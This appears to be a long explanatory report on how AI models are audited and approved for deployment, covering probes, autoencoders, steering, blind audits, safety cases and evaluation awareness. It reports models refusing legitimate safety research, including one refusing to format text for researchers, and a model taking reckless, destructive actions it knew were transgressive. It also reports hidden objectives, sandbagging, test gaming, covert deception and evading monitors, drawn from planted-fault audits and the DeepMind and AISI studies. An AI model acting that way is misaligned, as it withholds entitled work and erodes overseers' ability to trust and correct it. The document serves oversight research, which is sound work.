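The wording of a question greatly affects a model's answer. Models often answer "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" In the PyPI case, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the investigators described its answer as a private note. An investigator who asked only one version could have got a misleading figure.

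Anthropic still trusts chain-of-thought reading and follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both methods depend on the model's own account of why it acted. Experience may help researchers avoid misreading that account, but the account could still be mistaken or dishonest.

### Resampling

Resampling doesn't depend on the model's honesty. It measures how often the model repeats the behaviour after an investigator edits the record. For instance, the investigator might remove a sentence from an email and see how often the model still forwards the email to a competitor.

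The result is informative only when compared with reruns of the unedited record, and the comparison takes a fair number of reruns. If a model misbehaves in 45 of 100 reruns, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the investigator couldn't detect the effect of an edit that changed the true rate by only five points.

Comparisons are also less affected by bias in the grading. Investigators usually have a model grade the reruns, and a grader that is too strict will be too strict about both the edited and unedited versions. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in absolute rates.

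Resampling goes wrong mainly because a rerun differs from the original event. An edit may look artificial, and in longer reruns another model has to invent the responses of websites and software. The model may also keep misbehaving because the earlier part of the record shows it misbehaving. To measure the method's error rates, researchers would need records where they already knew what caused the behavior, for example from models they had trained to react to a specific cue.

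### Reading activations

The remaining methods need access to the model's internals. The simplest is a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's activations and looks for one specific property. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a weight to each number in the activation. A new activation with numbers h₁ to h_d then gets the score:

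w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b

A score above a chosen limit counts as an alarm. Researchers check the probe on examples they did not use for fitting, preferably from different kinds of situations.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published some of the better error rates in 2025. They tested probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, in situations such as concealing insider trading. When they set the alarm threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged its performance insufficient as a robust defence.

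If deception is rare, most of a probe's alarms may be false. Suppose 100 of a million responses are deceptive. A probe with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate would catch 95 of them but would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. A probe can also learn the wrong property. If all the dishonest examples in its training data concern money, it may detect talk about money instead of dishonesty. Probes are also limited to properties that researchers already know how to label.

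A sparse autoencoder is useful when researchers don't know what to look for. It is a second network that breaks each activation h into a short list of features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_kd_k

Each d is the direction the autoencoder has learned for one feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder may have millions of features, but training pushes it to reconstruct each activation with only a few. Researchers, or a model they use, then label each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active.

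An overseer can check a feature's label by testing whether it predicts which new passages activate the feature, and whether changing the feature changes the output as expected. Labels can be wrong or too broad, and some concepts have no feature of their own. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, so an overseer who knows what to look for is often better off with a probe.

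Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used in the PyPI case, produce a paragraph of English instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they work. One copy of the model turns an activation into text. A second copy sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction close to the original, and the measure of success is:

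1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This measure doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

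The explanations often contain false statements, however, and further training doesn't make them less frequent. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. Researchers can check a statement about the text the model was reading against the text itself, but it is much harder to check a statement about what the model was planning or suspecting.

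It therefore makes sense to use the explanations to generate hypotheses. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user really spoke Russian. This led researchers to look for and find training examples where somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. The training data confirmed the hypothesis, so the conclusion no longer depended on the autoencoder.

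The template lens is a much simpler tool. It scores a word by comparing an activation with the average activation that comes just before that word in a large collection of texts. A high score for "simulation" suggests that the model is representing something related to simulations, but it can't distinguish "this is a simulation" from "this is not a simulation". Anthropic considers it meaningful evidence when the template lens and a natural language autoencoder point to the same concept. Both read the same activations, though, so they can both miss relevant information in another part of the network.

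### Tracing and changing a computation

Researchers use attribution graphs to try to show how a model got from one prompt to one output. They break the model's activations into features and estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is a diagram of features connected by weighted arrows.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the attribution graph, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found features for "ends with 91" that were active before the model had used the tool and contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did. The model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A behavioural test would have shown that the model didn't mention the discrepancy,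 but not where its answer came from.

A graph describes a single prompt, so it can't show how often the same mechanism operates on other prompts. It can also be incomplete or too tangled to read. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Graphs are therefore useful for studying a few important outputs, but a rule couldn't depend on having such an explanation for every decision a model makes.

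Changing a representation to test a claim about it, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is called steering. Researchers choose a direction v, often the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, and add some multiple of it to the activation while the model is running:

h → h + αv

If the vector v represents honesty, for example, adding it should make the model more honest. Researchers need to compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same size, because any large enough disturbance will change the output.

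With a natural language autoencoder, researchers can choose the steering direction by editing text. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with the related words, and steered the model using the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited explanations. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense. Success is evidence that the representation influences the output, but failure is harder to interpret because the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer.

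Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled a model's output better than interpretability methods such as steering did. For an overseer, steering is mainly useful for checking whether something found in the activations matters.

### Blind audits

Blind audits measure how much these methods help someone who doesn't know what is wrong. Researchers train a fault into a model, and auditors have to find it.

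Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automatic systems that grade AI answers, even by exploiting errors in those systems. They then trained it not to reveal this objective. The model developed dozens of odd habits as a result, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and four teams of auditors tried to find the objective behind them. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed.

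The successful teams had both white-box access and the training data, so their success is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that interpretability tools had helped auditors mainly by leading them to the training data responsible for the motive. When Anthropic repeated the game with an AI auditor that had no access to that data, the auditor found the motive only 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

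One model is also too few for a general conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of training them in and two ways of training the model not to confess. One of the models, for example, gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

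| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
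| Steering toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model raised the auditor's success rate by producing many varied prompts. Without the helper, the auditor succeeded about 35% of the time with the same three techniques, no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text technique, the auditor never tried it. All three techniques count as black-box, but a commercial service may not offer them, so a contract for an external audit should specify them.

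The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. Steering toward honesty was especially harmful because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

Results varied widely between cases. Sparse autoencoders helped the auditor find a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's messages revealed the flattery in 15 of 16 attempts on one version. The invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on this. In another case, the autoencoder found relevant features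 about the format of programming competitions, but the auditor still failed to work out that the model was writing code to pass specific tests without solving the problem.

These results may understate how much interpretability tools can help a better auditor. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools. The results may also overstate how well the tools work, because a fault that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose gradually. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

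All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures misses but not false alarms. The audit with the best tool had a 42% miss rate. Even with no false alarms, an audit with that miss rate would multiply the odds of a fault by 0.42 if it found nothing, and the bank needed a multiplier below 0.19. A 5% chance of a fault would fall to about 2.2%, more than twice the bank's limit.

Behavioural methods have had clear failures too. *AuditBench* mentions a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five prompting techniques and Petri on models with as little as about 3% of their training data poisoned. It varied how much the auditors knew, from only that a hidden objective was possible to exactly what to look for. As the title indicates, the loyalty escaped the audits. Whether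 black-box or white-box access works better therefore depends on the fault, how it got into the model, and whether the auditor can see the training data.

### Whether interpretability can rule out deception

Some decisions seem to require evidence that a model has no hidden aim. A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model could tell its overseers whatever they want to hear, but its internal computations would be much harder to fake. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because it concerns what a model is trying to achieve.

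Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to find this argument convincing. In 2025, he argued that interpretability can't meet the standard applied to behavioural methods either. Researchers can collect evidence for or against a specific hypothesis, such as that a certain feature causes a model to lie. To show that nothing in the network causes it to lie, they would also have to know that they hadn't missed anything, and every tool for separating a network's overlapping concepts leaves something out. It's also unclear how much of a network they would need to understand, since even 99% might not be enough if the deceptive mechanism was in the remaining 1%.

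One possible answer is to run only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they could explain 99.9% of the model, they could build a version without the unexplained 0.1%, which would remove any deception hidden in it. This is a long way off, since existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of what happens in the small parts of models they cover, by one estimate from the discussion of Nanda's argument. The part researchers think they understand could also carry information they have misread.

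The case for interpretability is stronger when it is one source of evidence among several. It can find deception without being able to prove that deception is absent, and once an auditor has found a fault, they can often confirm it by other means, as with the mistranslated training examples. The faults it misses can also differ from those that behavioural tests miss. Nanda agrees that interpretability belongs in a portfolio of imperfect methods. Interpretability's advantage could be larger for commercial models than experiments suggest, because developers heavily train their products' outputs to appear friendly, which may make the outputs less informative than the internals.

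The disagreement matters less for a decision like RobotCorp's, where the planned safeguards do not depend on what the agent wants.

Both leading corporate teams have since turned to more practical goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from fully reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems, with measurable progress. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey considers this work more urgent because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative.

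Other evidence is still needed alongside newer tools. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, identifies words that a model has not output but that represent concepts it is currently reasoning with. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* expects it to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses, with many false positives and no guarantee of flagging everything important. According to the review, basically no existing interpretability technique does better.

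The maturity ratings below reflect how widely developers and auditors use each method and how well researchers have measured its errors. There is no official scale for this.

| Method | Question it answers | Main error | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | What does the model do in these situations, and how often? | Missing rare failures and untested situations | Standard practice |
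| Chain-of-thought reading | What reasons did the model write down? | Missing influences that the model left out | Standard practice, but becoming less informative |
| Follow-up questions | How does the model explain itself when asked? | Answers that depend on the wording | Used in investigations, with few measured error rates |
| Resampling | Which parts of the record change the behaviour? | Reruns that differ from the original event | Used in investigations, with few measured error rates |
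| Probes | Is a known property present in the activations? | Failing on cases unlike the training examples | Good measured error rates in limited settings |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which learned features are active? | Missing or mislabelled concepts | Research tool with mixed results in audits |
| Natural language autoencoders | What might the model be representing? | Invented details | New, but already used in audits before release |
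| Template lens | Is a concept related to this word active? | Single words without context | Supporting check |
| Attribution graphs | How did the model get from this prompt to this output? | Incomplete or unreadable graphs | Specialist research tool |
| Steering | Does changing this representation change the behaviour? | Side effects and false confessions | Useful check on other methods |

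## Approving a deployment

Whoever approves a deployment has to combine these different kinds of evidence into a judgement about how the model will behave in use. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement, so that others can see which evidence supports which conclusion and challenge any step that looks weak.

### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case begins with one claim about the system, called the top claim. Its writers divide it into smaller and smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. For each division, they give an argument for why the smaller claims, if true, would make the larger one true. Safety engineers call this notation Claims, Arguments, Evidence.

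Suppose the bank wants to try out its invoice agent with a limit of $300,000 a day on payments. Its safety case might look like this:

- **Top claim:** During the three-month trial, version 3 of the agent will not lose the bank more than $1 million.
  - **Argument:** The agent can lose money only by paying suppliers on the approved list or by paying somebody else, so two smaller claims cover every route.
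  - **Claim 1:** The agent cannot pay anyone who is not on the list.
    - **Evidence:** An engineer inspected the payment software, and it blocked all 500 test payments to outsiders.
  - **Claim 2:** Staff would notice fraud by listed suppliers and switch the agent off within two days, before it had lost more than $600,000.
    - **Evidence:** In a drill, staff found every planted invoice within two days.

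Suppose the agent also answers suppliers' emails. It could give away the bank's account details, and a thief could use them to take the money. This is a defeater for the argument, because the top claim could be false even if both smaller claims are true. The bank could address it by removing the agent's access to email, or by adding a third claim with its own evidence. Other defeaters weaken the evidence. If the staff knew about the drill in advance, claim 2 might still be true, but the drill would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

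AI safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that uses evidence alone to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Test scores can't support such a claim unless someone explains why the tests cover the ways an attack could happen.

The top claim also needs to specify the system, its setting, the harm and the period the claim covers. For example, if RobotCorp moves its coding agent from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, it has to revalidate the agent before the agent may add code to the product.

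Reviewers can find defeaters by going through a case one claim and one argument at a time. They can also look for real events that contradict a claim, or write a counter-case, which argues that the evidence does not justify the conclusion. Working separately before comparing notes helps, since a group tends to settle on whatever its first speaker noticed. The RobotCorp team produced a table of 18 defeaters. One, which the team rated as severe and did not resolve, was that the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond.

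A team can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. RobotCorp's case originally assumed that oversight would work as well on AI agents as on human employees. The team found no evidence for this, so it withdrew the assumption and relied on specific checks of the agent's code. If a doubt remains, the team should estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

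Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write the safety case only after a model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. A safety case started at deployment can easily become "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision already made. If developers started earlier, they could also use the case to guide choices about training, which are hard to reverse later.

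### Three arguments and the internals they depend on

Most arguments that a powerful model is safe enough belong to one of three types, and a real case usually combines them.

An inability argument is a case that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. It needs evidence that the model failed at the necessary tasks and reasons to believe that the testers got its best performance. For a weak model, this requires almost no knowledge of the model's internals. If the model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the argument has to rule that out, and evidence from activations becomes more useful.

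A safeguards argument is that permissions, monitoring and human checks would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. Engineers can inspect and test most of these safeguards without looking inside the model. They need a cautious estimate of the model's capabilities, but they don't need to know its goals. The model's internals matter if a safeguard is a probe, because the case then depends on the probe's error rates. Safeguards may also share a weakness, and the model may be able to influence them. Barrett and colleagues warn that an agent working inside a company could affect the safety case itself, for example by making it too complicated for the decision-maker to follow.

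A trust argument claims that the model wouldn't cause the harm even though it could. This argument needs the most knowledge of the internals. A model with good aims and a model that behaves well only when it expects somebody to be watching can produce identical test records. In terms of the odds calculation used for the bank, a clean record multiplies the odds that the model is untrustworthy by:

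P(clean record | untrustworthy) / P(clean record | trustworthy)

If both probabilities are close to 1, their ratio is too, and the record barely helps distinguish the two cases. The overseer needs evidence that would differ between them, which must come from the model's internals, its training, or situations in which it does not detect that it is being observed. The claim must also hold in untested situations.

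In 2024, Anthropic published three hypothetical outlines of safety cases for models that might be capable of sabotage. One relied on interpretability, one on safeguards and one on the incentives that training creates. The interpretability outline assumed better tools than existed at the time. An interpretability case would have to show that a plan for sabotage leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, that the tools reliably find this trace, and that they would still find it in deployment. Researchers can test the tools on models with planted faults, but the best audit method in *AuditBench* missed 42% of them. It is also hard to rule out plans that take a form the tools don't cover.

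| Argument | What it claims | Knowledge of internals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm if it tried | Little for weak models, more for models that might sandbag |
| Safeguards | The harm would not happen if the model tried | Little, unless a safeguard reads the activations |
| Trust | The model would not try | Most, because behaviour alone may not distinguish good aims from concealment |

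Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case showing that a model is aligned well enough to be harmless in any deployment. For now, an approval has to rely mainly on the model's inability to cause harm and on safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. They made no attempt to show that the model had good aims. Their argument has two steps:

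1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first step depends on an assumption about oversight. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that companies' ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them. To sabotage a company under similar oversight, an AI would therefore have to be about as skilled as those employees at avoiding detection.

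For the second step, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something forbidden and hide that it had done so. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor would miss it. In nine of the situational awareness tests, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file.

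The model did poorly on the situational awareness tests and on the two stealth tests just described, and Phuong and colleagues concluded that it had neither ability to a worrying degree. But on two of the five stealth tests, the comparison with people was evidence against that conclusion. In a test of whether models could push people toward bad decisions, current models succeeded without being noticed 35% to 56% of the time.

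Phuong and colleagues listed several defeaters themselves. The model might be sandbagging, there were few human results to compare it with, and companies might oversee AI agents less closely than employees.

### What the reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by Barrett and five others that took about four person-months. They judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google had used it for one. Google cites the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was only a research exercise, some of the reviewers' criticisms are less serious.

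The reviewers first had to work out what the case covered. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

They then looked for events that contradicted the assumption about oversight. Two such events required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

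The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the reviewers' own limit. Both incidents show that one change can do enormous damage after passing ordinary checks, and a model that needs to get only one change through may not need exceptional stealth. Both were accidents, though, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed.

Situational awareness and stealth may also be less necessary than the case assumes. A model with little situational awareness could find the information it needs in its instructions or in files it is allowed to read. A model with little stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight.

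The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do the specific tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. Many of the eleven situational awareness tests repeated the same idea, so the reviewers counted them as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation and chose not to act on it. The reviewers noted that the case used no interpretability methods to distinguish these explanations.

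Better interpretability would have helped with that objection, but the case would still have needed a specific deployment, a definition of severe harm and evidence that human oversight works. Someone reviewing a similar case should settle those three points before asking for access to activations.

### Why the case did not carry over to a customer

RobotCorp hoped to use DeepMind's case as part of its own case, much as a carmaker relies on a supplier's safety documents for a brake controller. Barrett and colleagues give several reasons this failed, besides the unresolved defeaters.

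DeepMind had assumed a certain quality of oversight within the company. A customer gets the model but not the people and systems that oversee it at Google. Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's case was therefore partly a safeguards argument, though DeepMind presented it as an inability argument.

RobotCorp's limits on harm, $10 million and no deaths, were also far below the reviewers' figures of $1 billion and 100 deaths. Evidence that a model can't cause a billion-dollar disaster is weak evidence that it can't cause a $20 million one, because smaller harms usually require less skill and attract less attention.

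Eleven of the 18 defeaters in RobotCorp's table concerned the inability argument it had adopted from DeepMind. The team concluded that there was a strong case for removing that argument and relying on safeguards.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply customers with a safety case for the model as a component. The safety case would list the conditions under which its claims hold, the model's known failure modes, and what the customer must do to stay within those conditions. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already provide documents like this. Without a safety case, each customer has to design its own safeguards for a model it can't inspect.

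### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is the main reason good behaviour in tests may mislead an approver. Suppose the bank had a behavioural test with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate, but a faulty agent always behaved well if it recognised the test. If it recognised the test with probability r, the miss rate would be:

r + (1 − r) × 0.10

The bank needed a miss rate below about 17.3%, so the test would be inadequate if r exceeded about 8%. With r at 50%, the miss rate would be 55%, and an agent that passed would have a 3.1% chance of being faulty.

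Evaluators can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, or by asking it afterwards whether it was. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used both methods on two versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when asked, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Counting mentions alone would have suggested that the newer model was less aware.

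Developers therefore also look at activations. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple probes distinguished contexts that resembled tests from those that resembled real use. Such a probe can reveal awareness that the model doesn't put into words, but it can't show whether that awareness affects what the model does.

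To find out whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, researchers use steering to suppress a direction associated with being tested, then repeat the behavioural tests. If the model behaves worse, and suppressing a random direction doesn't have the same effect, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

When Anthropic suppressed this direction in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Other results changed little. Anthropic offered two explanations, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests. Or checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it spots suspicious requests, and it would do the same check in deployment. The difference matters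 for approval because only the first explanation means that the tests made the model look safer than it is. Suppressing the direction also seemed to reduce the model's statements about being tested more than its unspoken awareness, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

Researchers can check steering on a model whose response to tests they already know. In one experiment, they trained a model to add type hints, labels for the kinds of data a program expects, only when it thought it was being evaluated. Steering the model toward "deployment" made it add fewer type hints. This is good evidence that steering can work, at least on a deliberately trained habit.

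It's unclear how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour in general, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of models with public weights. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one of these models, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. In another experiment, training models on documents about how evaluations are designed improved their safety scores without making them mention evaluations. An approver should therefore measure the effect on the model and behaviour in question.

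### Internals in recent system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risk assessment. These cards now regularly include findings from the model's internals. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

Some findings about a model's internals provide information that behavioural tests could not. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Clearer instructions might have solved the problem if the model had misunderstood what was allowed, but a model that knowingly crosses a limit needs different training or stronger safeguards. Anthropic also found that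 Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

However, the main conclusions about risk rested on other grounds. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of Anthropic's most capable model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that the new model showed no new concerning alignment properties.

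With comparisons like these, a developer doesn't have to build a new argument for every model. But if the assessment of the older model was wrong, the assessment of the newer one will contain the same mistake. By September, when Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, which its pre-release audits had not predicted.

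A worrying internal finding has not always prevented a release either. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's representation of being tested in April 2026, the model's deceptive behaviour increased more than that of any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model. Interpretability thus affects how Anthropic describes a model's risks, but the system cards give little sign that a particular result would have stopped a release. A developer that wants internal evidence to influence approval should decide beforehand what result would change the decision, as the bank did with its test.

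### AISI's search for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is AISI's most detailed published study of whether models would sabotage research. It relied on behaviour and written reasoning, without access to activations. The study tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 as research assistants inside an AI company, where each model had opportunities to sabotage AI safety work.

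The scenarios varied in four ways: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the model itself or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. In one scenario, the model might have to produce training data that would make its successor less inclined to protect itself. Another model, Sonnet 4.5, played the user and invented the results of any tools the model being tested called. If the model being tested refused or suspected a test, Sonnet 4.5 could go back and try a different approach.

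Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people who reviewed a sample of these found only false alarms. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help. They objected, for example, to research that would reduce models' autonomy or to taking part in their own training. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to format text describing the test scenarios for the researchers. An open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, but it's still a problem for a company that wants to use the model for safety research.

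The researchers also tested how realistic their scenarios were. They took tasks from AISI's own use of Claude as a coding assistant and reran them in the simulated environment. They then showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could reliably distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, often because the stakes were so high.

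AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* separates these two sources of awareness. Environment-driven awareness comes from unrealistic details, such as fake-looking tool results, and better simulations can reduce it. Task-driven awareness comes from what the model has to do. It is harder to remove, but it matters less if the model would meet the same kind of task in deployment, where it would probably be just as suspicious.

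Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its full chain of thought, so it may still have been aware. The Claude results are easier to interpret because Anthropic gave the researchers access to those models' full chain of thought.

The absence of sabotage in these scenarios would support using the models for similar work under supervision, but it is much weaker support for a trust argument. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of escaping detection, or after some trigger they didn't test. Using Sonnet 4.5 to run the tests may also be a weakness, since related models could share blind spots. Anthropic has tested for one bias of this kind (*Section 4b*). Claude Haiku 4.5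 gave better marks to records it was told Claude had written, while newer models such as Opus 4.6 hardly did so. This makes favouritism less of a worry for the newer models, but it doesn't show that they would notice each other's mistakes.

### When the evidence falls short

If the evidence doesn't support the deployment somebody proposed, it may support a smaller one. RobotCorp limited its agent to product developers, which reduced both the possible damage and the number of situations its case had to cover. Anthropic divided a release in 2026 by offering Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, which has additional safeguards, to the public, according to *Behold Mythos!*

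A developer can also release a model in stages and expand access if nothing goes wrong. The first stage should be large enough to reveal the failures that matter. Suppose a model handles 30,000 conversations in a pilot without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could be as high as one in 10,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. A staged release also provides little protection against a model that behaves well until it has more access, or against a harm too severe to allow even once.

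Approval can come with conditions, such as a limit on the tools a model may use or a requirement to repeat tests after an update. A condition works only if someone checks that it is met and has the authority to withdraw the model if it isn't. For example, if the case for approving a bank's payment agent depends on human review of every payment, the bank should suspend the agent when the reviewers fall behind.

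Delay makes sense if the developer can name evidence that would change the decision and expects to obtain it. RobotCorp's project review was a delay of this kind, as it was to decide whether to fund the missing safeguards and evidence. Delaying without a plan to obtain such evidence forgoes the model's benefits and leaves the approver no better informed.

DeepMind's case also provides examples of weaknesses that an approver can find without technical knowledge of the model.

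| Sign of a weak case | Example from DeepMind's case |
|---|---|
| The top claim is broader than the argument | The diagram claims that the model could not cause severe harm, while the text mostly discusses harm from scheming |
| The system is left unspecified | The top claim refers to "AI model X in deployment Y" |
| The tests cover only part of the system | The reviewers identified 11 components of a deployed system, including memory, tools and human reviewers, but the tests covered only the language model |
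| Nobody has justified the pass mark | DeepMind called its thresholds somewhat arbitrary |
| A source supports less than the case needs | A paper cited to show that severe harm requires situational awareness also describes failures that do not require it |
| Known defeaters remain open | DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable |
| The case has no clear expiry | It was meant to cover successors within four months, but no measurable change in the model would end it sooner |

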